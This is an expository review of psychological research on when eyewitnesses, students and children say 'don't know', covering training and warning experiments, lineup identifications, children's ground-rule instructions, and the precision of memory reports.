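| Unanswerable: said the thing was not there | 3.92 | 4.86 | 5.04 | 4.33 |
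| Accuracy on answerable questions | 60% | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Diagnosticity index | .41 | .89 | .53 | .47 |

Trained students fabricated answers to an average of two of the ten unanswerable questions, compared with three for untrained students. The group averages were 0.6 standard deviations apart (d = .60), which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Nearly all of the drop in fabrications was matched by a rise in statements that the thing was not in the video, while the number of "don't know" answers hardly differed. Greater caution alone would not produce this pattern, because it should make people say "don't know" more often.

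Scoboria and colleagues report that the training did not reduce output, meaning the number of questions students answered. This is clearly true for unanswerable questions, since the researchers count a rejection as an answer. On answerable questions, trained students said "don't know" to about 0.7 more questions in ten, though the difference was not statistically significant. They gave 17% fewer wrong answers and 4% fewer right ones than the untrained group, a withholding ratio of about 4.5.

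This ratio covers only the answers that trained students withheld beyond what untrained students did. It is also very imprecise. The trained group gave 0.17 fewer right answers on average, but with 27 students in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from one fewer to 0.7 more.

The warning was much less useful. Warned students said "don't know" to one more unanswerable question in ten (d = .68), but most of the extra "don't know" responses seem to have replaced correct rejections, which are more useful to a detective. Warned students gave 0.7 fewer correct rejections and only 0.3 fewer fabricated answers than unwarned students, and neither difference was statistically significant.

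On answerable questions, warned students gave 9% fewer right answers and 7% fewer wrong ones. The withholding ratio is about 0.8, close to the 1 expected if students withheld answers indiscriminately. This ratio is no more precise than the one for training, but accuracy was 67% with or without the warning, so there is no sign that the warning helped students choose which answers to withhold.

### The diagnosticity index

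Scoboria and colleagues combined the results from answerable and unanswerable questions in the diagnosticity index, a measure they adapted from research on police lineups. The index is the logarithm of the diagnosticity ratio described earlier. It is 0 when right answers to answerable questions are as common as fabricated answers to unanswerable ones, and it rises as right answers become relatively more common.

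The index averaged .89 for trained students and .41 for untrained ones, a statistically significant difference. Because the index is a logarithm, these averages correspond to ratios of about 2.4 and 1.5. In the warning study, the index averaged .47 with the warning and .53 without it, or ratios of about 1.6 and 1.7. That difference was not significant.

The index can miss a drop in right answers, because it stays the same when a witness's right answers and fabrications both halve. It also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. In the training study, the improvement came entirely from fewer fabrications, and trained students gave slightly fewer right answers than untrained ones.

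The two comparison groups also show how much such results can vary by chance. The researchers treated students without training in the first study and students without a warning in the second the same way, but the first group rejected 3.9 of the ten unanswerable questions and the second rejected 5.0. The trained students rejected 4.9, slightly fewer than the second group, which had no training. The fall in fabrications is more convincing, because both comparison groups fabricated at least three answers in ten and the trained students only two.

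### Training compared with an instruction to be cautious

The training asked students how certain they were, which could raise their criterion, but it also made them consider whether a question could be answered at all. Skopicz-Radkiewicz, Derda and Niedźwieńska (2023) tried to separate these effects in *It was not mentioned*. This work was part of the thesis Higham assessed, and his review describes the experiments.

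In the first experiment, participants watched a video of a burglary, then answered answerable and unanswerable questions. One group received the training developed by Scoboria and colleagues, another received an instruction to use a stricter criterion for reporting answers, and a third received neither. Participants later answered the questions again, after being told not to say "don't know", and rated their confidence. The researchers used these ratings to measure resolution.

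The trained group did best on unanswerable questions. The group with the stricter criterion gave fewer wrong answers than the group given no instruction, but no fewer right ones. Training did not improve resolution, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The result for the stricter criterion matters more for don't-know instructions because it suggests that asking people to be cautious can remove errors without removing true answers, even if they become no better at judging their memories. Higham takes the lack of any trade-off to mean that participants' resolution was already very high. If so, they already knew which of their answers were doubtful and only needed a reason to withhold them. That would also explain why training did not improve resolution, since it had little room to improve.

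Higham objects to the experiment's sample size and its measure of resolution. The researchers chose their sample size assuming a very large effect (d = .83), a figure they took from the earlier training study. By his calculation, an experiment with three groups needs 93 participants to detect an effect of that size reliably and 252 to detect a medium one. A modest loss of right answers could therefore have gone unnoticed. The finding that training left resolution unchanged depends on a measure Higham had not seen anywhere else in the literature, and he asked how it compared with conventional ones.

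The second experiment tested whether the training works by keeping people aware that a question may have no answer. Participants had the training, a "not shown" response option for every question, both, or neither. Skopicz-Radkiewicz and colleagues found that the option and the training had similar effects, and concluded that constant awareness of unanswerable questions is a key factor.

According to Higham, participants who had both the training and the option to say "don't know" did better still. The researchers inferred that the training did more than make people aware of the option. Higham thinks awareness might still explain the whole effect, because people may stop noticing a response option after a few questions, and the training may have kept them alert to it.

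Even if awareness matters, there is a possible explanation for why Scoboria and colleagues' warning failed. It came only once, before the questions began, and did not tell students how to respond to a question without an answer. They already had permission to say "don't know", so they gave that response. The "not shown" option, in contrast, was available for every question and supplied the right response. Skopicz-Radkiewicz (2023) attributes the training's success to a better understanding of the memory task, which includes knowing how to respond to an unanswerable question.

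Witnesses who understand that some questions have no answer may fabricate less, even without a stricter criterion or better resolution. This understanding helps mainly with questions about things that were never in the video, and helps little when a witness misremembers a detail that was shown.

### Practising the rule in a conversation

The students in these experiments answered a fixed list of questions about a film, which is unlike most police interviews. For *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events*, researchers interviewed 117 adults in Canada and Australia about important events in their own lives, such as weddings and serious injuries. Half were aged 18 to 40 and the rest were 60 or older.

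One group of participants received no rules. A second group was told they could say "I don't know", say "I don't understand" and correct the interviewer's mistakes. A third group was given the same rules and practised each one. To practise saying "I don't know", they answered a question about what they had eaten for lunch on 8 October 2012.

During the conversation, interviewers used obscure words, made deliberate mistakes about what the person had told them, and asked about things the person probably could not know. For example, they might ask someone who had left a wedding early when the last guest went home. *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events* reports that people who practised the rules went along with fewer of these problematic questions than people who received no rules. In 2020, Ali and colleagues found a similar benefit of practice when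 adults described a film.

Asking about real events makes the interviews more lifelike, but the researchers could not check the answers. They could not be sure, for example, that a participant really did not know when the last guest went home, so they only counted how often people said "don't know". Accuracy, quantity and the withholding ratio are therefore unknown.

### Identifying a suspect

Witnesses also have to decide whether a person is the one they saw. In a showup, the police present a single suspect, and in a lineup they place the suspect among people known to be innocent. A witness can identify someone or reject everyone, and either response may be wrong. In The Jury Expert (2013), a magazine for trial consultants, psychologists Nathan Weber and Tim Perfect describe two experiments on adding a "don't know" option.

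In their first experiment, 420 people watched a video of a crime and later saw one photograph, which showed the offender for half of them and an innocent person for the other half. All the witnesses were told beforehand that the photograph might not show the offender. One group had to click "Yes" or "No", a second could also click "Don't know", and a third typed an answer in their own words.

Only 2% of the 139 witnesses who answered in their own words wrote "don't know" or something similar, although they were free to do so. Of the 140 who had a "Don't know" button, 19% clicked it. This comparison does not isolate the effect of telling witnesses they may say "don't know", because the button also kept the option in view while they decided, as the "not shown" response did in the Polish experiment.

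With the button, a larger share of both identifications and rejections were correct. Neither the number of correct identifications nor the number of correct rejections fell. Taken literally, this means nearly all of the witnesses who clicked "Don't know" would otherwise have made a mistake. The withholding ratio would then have no finite value.

That is probably too favourable. Only about 70 witnesses in each group saw the real offender. If about half of them would normally identify the offender, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is around 17 percentage points, so the button could have prevented some correct identifications without the experiment detecting it.

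The second experiment in *How should witnesses regulate the accuracy of their identification decisions* (Perfect and Weber, 2012) tested 439 witnesses with lineups of six people. Some witnesses first made a forced choice and then a decision under free report, while others did so in the reverse order. An identification of the suspect was stronger evidence of guilt when the witness's first decision was under free report than when it was a forced choice, and the loss of quantity was small.

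Koriat and Goldsmith's model only partly explained these decisions. In one version, witnesses judge how strongly they remember the best candidate and compare that with a criterion, but this could not account for all of the results. Perfect and Weber suggest that witnesses also use other information. Lineups differ from the general-knowledge tests behind the model because the correct response may be to reject every candidate.

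The option again did not reduce correct identifications, but it did reduce correct rejections of lineups without the offender. Some witnesses who would have said that the offender was not there said "don't know" instead, much as the warned students did in the burglary interviews. Weber and Perfect consider this loss unimportant, since the witness does not pick the suspect in either case and the decision is unlikely to reach a court. But it might matter to an innocent suspect, because a definite rejection can help to clear them.

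Jonathan Vallano and Steve Charman, two psychologists who replied in the same issue, argue that a "don't know" has some value for an innocent suspect too. Witnesses say it more often when the offender is not in the lineup, so it is weak evidence of innocence. A witness who says it can also still view another lineup, whereas one who has already picked an innocent person loses credibility.

Police could instead ask witnesses how confident they are, but Weber and Perfect prefer the "don't know" option because witnesses rate their confidence after deciding, when people tend to look for reasons why they were right. Weber and Perfect cite Jennifer Thompson, who wrongly identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. Thompson took four to five minutes to choose him but was later completely certain.

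In a further experiment, unpublished at the time, Charman and a colleague found that a "don't know" option reduced mistaken identifications without reducing correct ones, even when the instructions strongly suggested that the witness should pick someone. Vallano and Charman still advise against sweeping conclusions, because most changes to lineups that prevent mistaken identifications also prevent some correct ones. For example, early research on sequential lineups, in which witnesses see one person at a time, found fewer mistaken identifications and no loss of correct ones. When researchers later combined the results of many experiments, they found fewer correct identifications too.

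## Children taught the "don't know" rule

When adults ask young children questions, they usually know the answers already. Lamb and Brown (2006), in *Conversational apprentices*, note that adults typically test what children know and expect short replies. A parent who points to a picture and asks what animal it shows is happy with a guess, so a child has no reason to expect that a police officer asking about the colour of a stranger's car doesn't want one.

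Guidelines for interviewing children advise interviewers to explain ground rules, which are short instructions about how the interview will work. One is the don't-know instruction. Others tell children to correct the interviewer's mistakes, or explain that the interviewer was not there and does not know what happened. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015), in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*, found far more research on the don't-know instruction than on any other ground rule.

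### Why children guess

Children will even try to answer questions that make no sense. In 1980 Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" *The Effect of Pre-Interview Training and Warnings on Children's Eyewitness Testimonies* (Jost, 1998) reports that some children first said they didn't know. The interviewer repeated the question until they answered, and children then justified their answers.

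Whether children say "don't know" also depends on the form of the question. Brubacher and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which five- and six-year-olds could tell sensible questions from silly ones when asked to. When asked to answer the questions instead, the children said "don't know" to "Where do circles live?" but gave an answer to "Is a box louder than a knee?" A yes/no question supplies two possible answers, so a child can pick one without searching for anything.

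Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, tested question format and social pressure together. They staged an event for 149 children aged five to nine, and the interviewer either attended or missed it. The children did well on answerable questions throughout. They were more likely to say "don't know" to an unanswerable question if it began with a word such as "what" or "who" than if it was a yes/no question. They were also more likely to say it to an interviewer who had missed the event, perhaps because they did not think this interviewer was testing them.

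Social pressure is only part of the explanation, because young children often believe they know things they don't. In *Escape From Metaignorance*, Rohwer, Kloo and Perner (2012) hid a toy in a box and asked 92 children, aged from nearly three to seven, whether they knew which toy it was. Children who had not seen any toys beforehand admitted 91% of the time that they didn't know, and even the three-year-olds rarely claimed to know.

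The result was different when the experimenter first showed the children two toys and then hid one in a box without letting them see which. About 70% of the time, children under six claimed to know which toy was in the box and insisted on it when asked if they were just guessing. Six- and seven-year-olds did this 6% of the time. Many of them also claimed to know at first, but nearly all of these admitted to guessing when asked.

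In a second experiment, children saw two, three, five or ten toys before the experimenter hid one. A guess among ten toys is wrong nine times out of ten, yet children were about as likely to say they knew which toy was hidden with ten toys as with two. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that young children do not consider how likely they are to be wrong, and that they think they know an answer when a plausible one comes to mind easily.

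In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, this is a failure of monitoring, so a don't-know instruction should help these children as little as the option to skip helped adults facing deceptive questions. According to *Knowing minds* (Kloo, Sodian and colleagues, 2021), children firmly understand what they know and don't know from around age six.

### Fifteen experiments on the rule

Brubacher and colleagues found 15 experiments, in 12 articles, that gave the don't-know instruction to some children and not to others. Children practised saying "I don't know" before the interview in seven of the experiments but not in six others. The remaining two gave some children feedback after every answer, so they fit neither group.

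| How children learned the rule | Experiments | Ages | Effect | Experiments with a reported loss of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The interviewer only stated it | 3 | 3 to 5 in two, 6 to 10 in one | No gain in accuracy | 0 |
| The interviewer explained it thoroughly, without practice | 3 | 3 to 7 | Clear benefits in all three | 0 |
| Children practised it | 7 | 3 to 13 | Benefits in six | 2 |
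| Some children got rewards, penalties and feedback | 2 | 6 to 8, and adults | Best answers with rewards and penalties | 0 |

Stating the rule alone had little effect, and the explanations that worked were much more specific. In one experiment, children aged three to five spent 20 minutes watching a fox puppet in situations where he should say "I don't know". In another, the interviewer told children to say "I don't know" if someone asked the age of the grandmother in a story they had heard, because the story did not give her age.

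The one experiment in which practice did not help was unusual in two ways. One assistant taught the rules and another conducted the interview, an arrangement that other research has linked to lower accuracy. The children also answered 69% of misleading questions correctly, which left less room for improvement.

The results show no clear pattern by age. The two experiments in which the instruction had no effect involved children aged five or younger, but thorough explanations helped children of the same age. The two groups that gave fewer correct answers after the instruction were older, one aged seven and the other nine to thirteen. Brubacher and colleagues found no clear minimum or maximum age at which ground rules improve children's answers.

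They do not sort the results by question type, but several experiments found that children given the don't-know instruction made fewer errors on misleading questions. A misleading question assumes something false, so it is unanswerable in the sense used here. One example is asking what time a clock showed when there was no clock. In an experiment by Mulder and Vrij, children aged four to ten saw two actors have an argument. Jost reports that children given the instruction answered 21% of questions wrongly, compared with 46% for the others, and said "don't know" to 33%, compared with 16%. If the remaining answers were all correct, the instruction raised the share of correct answers from 38% to 46%. Three of the four questions were misleading, so most of these correct answers would have been rejections of a false assumption.

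The rule is probably less safe than a count of two losses in 15 experiments suggests. Brubacher and colleagues included only published work, which may favour experiments that found benefits. Experiments that detected no loss may also have had too few children to detect one. The table also doesn't show that practice causes the losses, because the experiments with practice differed in other ways. Most of them interviewed children at least a week after the event, while most of those without practice interviewed them the same day.

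### Practice with questions children can answer

Two research teams found that children gave fewer correct answers after practice. When the teams changed the practice, they no longer found this loss. Gee, Gregory and Pipe (1999), in *What colour is your pet dinosaur?*, interviewed 157 children aged nine to thirteen about a visit to a science centre about a week earlier. The interview included both misleading and ordinary questions, some open and some closed (with answers to choose from). Half of the children had a short training session first.

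In the training, the interviewer told children to say so when they did not know an answer or thought there wasn't one. They then practised on questions such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?", where the right answer was "I don't know", and "What colour is your pet dinosaur?", which needed correcting. The interviewer praised them for saying "don't know" and told them it was fine to correct a mistake.

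In the first study, trained children made fewer errors on misleading questions but also gave fewer correct answers to ordinary ones. They had been rewarded on every practice question for not giving an ordinary answer, and they seem to have carried this habit into the interview. For the second study, Gee and colleagues added practice questions that children could answer, and encouraged and praised correct answers. Trained children again made fewer errors on misleading questions, this time without a detectable loss of correct answers to ordinary ones.

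Saywitz and Moan-Hardie had found the same pattern in 1994 with seven-year-olds who had seen actors stage an argument in their classroom two weeks before. Their more elaborate training used a story about a child who went along with leading questions, visual reminders and a review. It reduced errors, but children overused "don't know" and gave fewer correct answers. In a second experiment, the researchers put more emphasis on children's ability to answer correctly and less on admitting ignorance, and the loss of correct answers disappeared. Developers who train language models to abstain face a similar choice over the mix of training examples.

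The agreement between the two teams makes balanced practice a plausible remedy, but both compared one experiment with a later one that used different children. A stronger test would randomly assign children in the same experiment to balanced or unbalanced practice. The groups were also small. If Gee and colleagues divided their 157 children about equally between the two studies, each group had about 40 children, so the second study could have missed a modest loss.

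Jost's undergraduate thesis, which Gee supervised, tried balanced practice with younger children and did find a loss. Jost showed 86 children aged six to eight a 14-minute film about a girl who uncovers a bird-smuggling operation. The next day they listened to a summary of it with five false details. Half of them then trained on six practice questions. The right answer was "don't know" for two questions and "neither" for another two. The last two were easy, such as whether the child was a boy or a girl.

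All the children then answered 20 questions, each with two suggested answers. The table gives the average number of each response. It combines two sets of five ordinary questions that Jost reports separately, and its accuracy and quantity figures are calculated from the averages.

| Questions | Response | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary | Right | 7.53 | 6.23 |
| | Wrong | 2.42 | 2.00 |
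| | "Don't know" | 0.04 | 1.77 |
| | Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| | Quantity | 75% | 62% |
| 5 misleading | Chose a suggested answer | 4.19 | 1.35 |
| | Said neither was right | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| | "Don't know" | 0 | 0.65 |
| 5 about details falsified in the summary | Right | 2.26 | 1.67 |
| | Wrong | 2.74 | 2.58 |
| | "Don't know" | 0 | 0.74 |

The training worked very well on misleading questions. Untrained children made up an answer to 84% of them, while trained children did so for 27%, mostly because trained children said that neither suggestion was right.

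The training did not improve accuracy on ordinary questions. Trained children gave 17% fewer wrong answers but also 17% fewer right ones, a withholding ratio of 1. They did worse on questions about details falsified in the summary, where right answers fell by 26% and wrong ones by only 6%, probably because many children believed the false details.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss of knowledge, because an untrained child who guessed between the two suggested answers had an even chance of being right. Jost also counted "neither" as an error on ordinary questions, which may hide some reduction in wrong guesses.

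It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the practice, because the interviewer reminded trained children after every question that they could say "don't know" or "neither". Untrained children could give these replies too, but nobody mentioned them. The reminders may have made the trained children overuse both replies, and two easy practice questions may have been too few to prevent this.

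### Maltreated four- to seven-year-olds

Children who give evidence about abuse are often younger than those in the experiments by Gee and colleagues. *Don't know responding in young maltreated children* (McWilliams, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with 301 maltreated children in total, aged four to seven. The children watched videos and answered questions beginning with words such as "what" and "where", some of them about details that were not in the videos. The don't-know instruction reduced both wrong and right answers.

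When children were asked about details that were in the video, errors fell slightly in the smaller first study, but not statistically significantly, and right answers did not fall. In the second study, both fell significantly and by similar amounts. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews* quotes the researchers' explanation that children instructed to say "don't know" said it more often in general. This suggests that they became more cautious without getting better at judging which answers to withhold.

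The instruction made children less likely to point out that a detail they were asked about was not in the video. Like the warned students in the burglary interviews, they sometimes gave the less informative answer "don't know" instead.

McWilliams and colleagues also found that children guessed more often when asked about colours and numbers than when asked about other details. In the first study, when the thing asked about was not in the video, these questions led to more errors and fewer corrections. In the second, which matched the content of the two kinds of question, children said "don't know" less often to questions about colours and numbers. Children can easily name a colour or a number, so these questions may create the same false sense of knowledge as the two toys in the hiding experiment.

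The researchers had expected the instruction to work better on questions about other details, where children were less inclined to guess. It did have a larger effect on those questions, but a harmful one, because children lost the most corrections there.

McWilliams and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first study, some children practised saying "I don't know" and also promised aloud to say it when they did not know an answer. Adding the promise worked no better than practice alone. In the second, some children were told to correct the interviewer as well as say "don't know", but this did not restore the lost corrections.

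These results conflict with the second study by Gee and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare. These children were several years younger and watched a video instead of visiting a science centre. All of them had also suffered maltreatment, so the studies cannot show whether it affected how they responded to the instruction. Their age is a more likely explanation, because children under six judge their own knowledge poorly.

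### What the interviewer knows, and what an answer is worth

An interviewer can also reduce guessing by making clear that the interview is not a test. For *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions* (2011), Waterman and Blades staged an event in the classrooms of six- and eight-year-olds. In their first experiment, instructions before the interview led the younger children to say "don't know" to more unanswerable questions, without reducing their correct answers to answerable ones.

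This result does not test a don't-know instruction, although it looks like the ideal outcome of one. According to Brubacher and colleagues, all the children had permission to say "don't know", but the interviewer told only some of them that she had not been at the event. The eight-year-olds did not benefit from this reminder, perhaps because permission alone was enough for them.

Mulder and Vrij tested a don't-know instruction and a statement that the interviewer had not been there, separately and together. Telling children that the interviewer had not been there reduced wrong answers to misleading questions in both age groups, with or without the don't-know instruction. Children who heard both were the most selective about when they said "don't know". In an experiment by Cordón and colleagues, children did best when they were given three rules, about saying "don't know", the interviewer's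 ignorance and tricky questions. Children given fewer of these rules heard irrelevant ones instead, such as taking turns to speak, so the benefit did not come simply from hearing more instructions.

In the second experiment by Waterman and Blades, some children could tell the whole story in their own words before the questions began. These children said "don't know" to more of the unanswerable yes/no questions than the other children did, and the younger ones also gave more correct answers to answerable questions. Telling the story may have helped them remember the event, since caution does not explain the extra correct answers.

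In an experiment by Roebers and Fernandez (2002), as described by Brubacher and colleagues, children aged six to eight and a group of adults watched a video and answered questions about it three weeks later. Some had to answer every question, and others could say "don't know". A third group could also say "don't know", but gained a token for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. They neither gained nor lost a token for saying "don't know". Children could exchange their tokens for a prize at the end.

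At every age, answers were best in the group with token rewards and penalties and worst in the group that had to answer. The token group also said "don't know" most often. Even six-year-olds can therefore withhold answers sensibly when they have a reason to. Brubacher and colleagues don't report accuracy and quantity separately, so it is unclear how many right answers people withheld out of caution.

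After each question, people could also tell from the tokens whether they had been right, so they could learn which answers to distrust. In 2005 Roebers and Schneider compared rewards alone, feedback alone, both and neither. Rewards and feedback together again produced the best answers at all ages. Police cannot use this method because they do not know which answers are right, and rewarding a child for particular answers would undermine the evidence.

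### Practice and current guidance

Practising the rule makes children say "don't know" more often, but does not always make their accounts more accurate. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* (Brown, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Danby and colleagues in which five- to nine-year-olds described an event they had taken part in. Children who had practised the rule used it more than those who had only heard it, but their accounts were no more accurate.

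Brown and colleagues taught three ground rules to 99 children, 44 of whom had intellectual disabilities. Many understood the rules after a simple explanation, but they seldom used them in the interview, and children who did well when practicing them were no more likely to use them. A child's developmental level predicted accuracy better than use of the rules did. But children who used the rules resisted suggestive questions better, even after the researchers accounted for developmental level.

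One possible reason is that practice questions about an interviewer's pet or middle name are too unlike questions about a remembered event. *Ground Rules in Forensic Interviews*, a New Zealand thesis, tested this idea with 93 children aged five to twelve who took part in a staged event at school. Two to three weeks later, they practised the rules in ways that resembled the real interview to different degrees. The type of practice did not significantly affect how they handled questions designed to elicit "I don't know", or their overall accuracy.

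Specialists in Europe still recommend ground rules. They advise interviewers to tell children not to guess, to say when they do not know or remember something, and to correct mistakes. They also advise interviewers to adapt the rules to each child's level of development and check that the child understands them. The specialists acknowledge that there is little research on how well children understand such rules or how the rules affect their accounts.

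They also recommend a practice conversation about something harmless, such as a recent birthday party, in which the child learns to answer open questions with a full account. In the main interview, the interviewer should ask open questions and use more specific ones only when necessary. Children then have fewer chances to guess, whether or not they remember the don't-know rule.

Guidelines differ on when to explain the rules. *Achieving Best Evidence* puts them early in the interview but lets interviewers repeat them after the child's own account, before specific questions begin. The widely used interview protocol of the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development originally put them at the start. A revised version moves them to after the practice conversation, by which point the child has told the interviewer something the interviewer did not know. Brubacher and colleagues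 suggest also using that conversation to practise the "don't know" rule, for instance by asking what happened at the football park after the child went home. They found no experiment that tested this. In real cases, interviewers do not always accept a "don't know" even after inviting it.

McWilliams and colleagues do not advise interviewers to drop the don't-know instruction, since other research supports it for older children and for children who have not been maltreated. They add that if a child eagerly guesses the name of the interviewer's dog when asked a practice question, the interviewer knows to be careful with questions that are easy to guess at. For colours and numbers, they advise asking more open questions where possible and following a brief answer with a request to say more, which may show whether the child remembers the detail or guessed.

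## What a "don't know" can mean, and partial answers

The experiments described so far mostly count a "don't know" as a withheld answer, but people also say it when they have something to report. Suppose an interviewer asks a witness what the burglar's dog looked like. The witness might say "I don't know" because:

- nothing about a dog comes to mind
- a candidate such as "brown" comes to mind, but with too little confidence
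- the question is unclear, for instance because there were two burglars
- the witness is fairly sure that there was no dog.

Koriat and Goldsmith's model covers only cases where no answer comes to mind or the person doubts the one that does. A witness who thinks there was no dog has information a detective could use, but a don't-know instruction may make the witness less likely to volunteer it, as happened with the maltreated children.

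Lorraine Hope, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, lists further reasons, some of which have nothing to do with memory. People may distrust the interviewer, fear the consequences of talking, or want to protect someone. They may know the answer, and permission to say "I don't know" then gives them an easy way to withhold it.

### Deciding that something was not there

Scoboria and colleagues describe Mazzoni and Kirsch's theory that people who search their memory for a detail and find nothing try to explain why. They may decide that they have forgotten the detail, that it will come back to them, that it must have been there even though they can't remember it, or that it was never there. The explanation they choose depends partly on how distinctive and plausible the detail is. A witness can reasonably rule out a large barking dog they don't remember, but not a small picture on the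 wall.

Goldsmith and colleagues point out that a witness may therefore have two decisions to make. The witness first decides whether any candidate answer is good enough to give. If there is no candidate, the witness then decides whether they are sure enough to say that the thing never happened. A witness who is not sure enough to do either answers "don't know".

Scoboria and colleagues suggest that people also say "don't know" because repeatedly replying "that wasn't there" might seem unhelpful. The evidence for this is mixed. In Scoboria and Fisico's experiments, students said "don't know" to unanswerable questions more often than they rejected them, but in the later burglary studies, the untrained and unwarned students did the reverse.

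### Asking what the witness meant

An interviewer can find out what a "don't know" means by asking. For *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2008) showed people a video and then asked them answerable and unanswerable questions, some of them misleading. They hypnotised some of the participants, because hypnosis can distort memory. They then asked what each "don't know" had meant, and a third of the time it meant that the detail had not been in the video.

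When the researchers recoded these replies as statements that the detail was absent, estimated accuracy on answerable questions fell. The details in those questions had been in the video, so people who thought they were absent had made errors that were originally recorded as "don't know".

The table illustrates the size of the change for the untrained students in the burglary experiment if a third of their "don't know" replies to each kind of question also meant "it was not there". The percentages come from the group averages, so they differ slightly from the published ones.

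| Questions | Response | As recorded, out of 10 | After recoding a third of "don't knows" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| | Wrong | 3.26 | 3.97 |
| | "Don't know" | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| | Accuracy | 59% | 54% |
| Unanswerable | Said the thing was not there | 3.92 | 4.95 |
| | Fabricated answer | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| | "Don't know" | 3.08 | 2.05 |
| | Correct share of replies other than "don't know" | 57% | 62% |

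Quantity stays at 46%, because a mistaken denial is not a right answer however it is coded. The real shares could differ between the two kinds of question. Some "don't know" replies may also mean "it was there, but I can't remember it", which is an error if the question is unanswerable.

Fisico found changes in the same directions when interviewers asked witnesses to clarify. Accuracy rose on unanswerable questions and fell on answerable ones, and witnesses gave more answers in total. Clarification can expose existing mistakes, so the fall doesn't show that it damaged anyone's memory. But a detective who doesn't know which questions are answerable can't tell which of the new denials to believe.

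This also complicates the results of don't-know instructions. If an instruction leads people to say "don't know" where they would otherwise have wrongly said "that wasn't there", accuracy rises even though their beliefs haven't changed. The way researchers count "don't know" answers can also distort comparisons between groups. In the 2008 experiment, recoding lowered accuracy more for hypnotised people than for the others, so counting every "don't know" as a withheld answer had made hypnosis look less harmful than it was.

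### Familiarity without knowledge

People are also less willing to say "don't know" when part of a question feels familiar, even if they know no more about the answer. Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues tested this with pairs of unrelated words in *Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (2013). Students rated 180 words for pleasantness, then studied 60 word pairs for two and a half seconds each. The first word of each pair later served as the cue. Half of these cues had appeared among the 180 words, which made them familiar without revealing anything about their partners.

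In the test, students saw each cue with three words and picked its partner or said "don't know". Across the first three experiments, the 96 students said "don't know" to 29% of the familiar cues and 34% of the others. In one of these experiments, students also estimated beforehand how likely they were to recognise the partner. Their estimates averaged 51% for familiar cues and 43% for the others.

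In the third experiment, the 36 students made a forced choice after each free one, so we can calculate what they withheld. The last three rows are approximate.

| | Familiar cue | Other cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right under forced report | 69% | 68% |
| "Don't know" | 29% | 35% |
| Accuracy under free report | 81% | 83% |
| Quantity under free report | 58% | 54% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 58% | 66% |
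| Right answers withheld | 16% | 21% |
| Withholding ratio | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The forced-report scores show that familiarity did not improve memory. It made students more willing to give both right and wrong answers, but did not significantly change their ability to tell the two apart. Hanczakowski and colleagues call this an illusion of knowledge. It did little harm here because every question had an answer and the students often knew it, so enough of the extra answers were right to keep accuracy about the same.

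When a question has no correct answer, any response other than "don't know" is an error. Krogulska, Skóra and colleagues (2019), in *Translating (lack of) memories into reports*, asked people to recognise details they had never taken in. In three experiments, people who were first reminded of the original context said "don't know" less often and made more errors. *When items become context* describes a related effect with pictures. People were more likely to say they had seen a background scene before if they were shown the objects that had originally appeared with it, whether or not they had seen the scene.

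Interviewers often ask witnesses to picture the surroundings of a crime again because it can help them remember. These experiments suggest that it may also lead them to fabricate more about things they never saw. A don't-know instruction could counteract this by making witnesses more cautious, but it would not remove their false sense of knowing.

### Choosing how precise to be

Witnesses can also give a less precise answer instead of withholding one. Psychologists call the precision of an answer its grain size. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer proposed in 2002 that people give the most precise answer that passes their report criterion.

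Suppose the police know that a car left a house between noon and midnight, and ask a witness exactly when. The car left at 5:23 p.m., and the witness wants to be at least 80% sure before answering. The confidence figures are invented:

| Possible answer | Witness's confidence | Time the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "5:23" | 10% | 1 minute |
| "Between 5:15 and 5:30" | 50% | 15 minutes |
| "Between 5 and 6" | 90% | 1 hour |
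| "Between noon and midnight" | 100% | 12 hours |
| "I don't know" | – | 12 hours |

The rule predicts that the witness will say "between 5 and 6". That answer eliminates eleven of the twelve hours, so detectives know which part of a suspect's alibi to check. If the interviewer insists on an exact time, the same witness will say "I don't know", and the police learn nothing.

Coarser answers also complicate scoring. A witness can reach 100% accuracy by being vague enough, and the number of answers scored as correct depends on how precise they must be. If a researcher accepts only "5:23", a witness who narrows the time down to an hour gets no credit.

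Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer tested their rule with general-knowledge questions about dates, ages, distances and similar quantities. People gave a precise and a coarse answer to each question, such as a three-year and a ten-year period for Boris Becker's last Wimbledon title. They then chose which answer to submit, either as an imagined expert witness before a government committee or for money. They chose the precise answer about 55% of the time, and chose the coarse one mostly when they had little confidence in the precise one.

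In the experiment with money, a precise right answer gained five points, a coarse right answer gained one, and any wrong answer lost one. If the precise answer has probability p of being right, it scores an average of 5p − (1 − p), or 6p − 1, points. A coarse answer with probability q of being right scores an average of 2q − 1. The precise answer therefore scores higher on average whenever p is greater than q/3. Someone who is 90% sure of the coarse answer should still give the precise one if it has more than a 30% chance of being right.

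People do not seem to make this comparison. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008), a single cut-off on confidence in the precise answer explained about 90% of the choices, while a model that weighed the expected value of both answers explained 76%. People used a lower cut-off, though, when precise answers paid more.

Their judgement is also less reliable than the rule requires. People tend to be overconfident in precise answers, but much less overconfident, and sometimes underconfident, in coarse ones. Goldsmith and colleagues note that this would bias people towards answers that are too precise.

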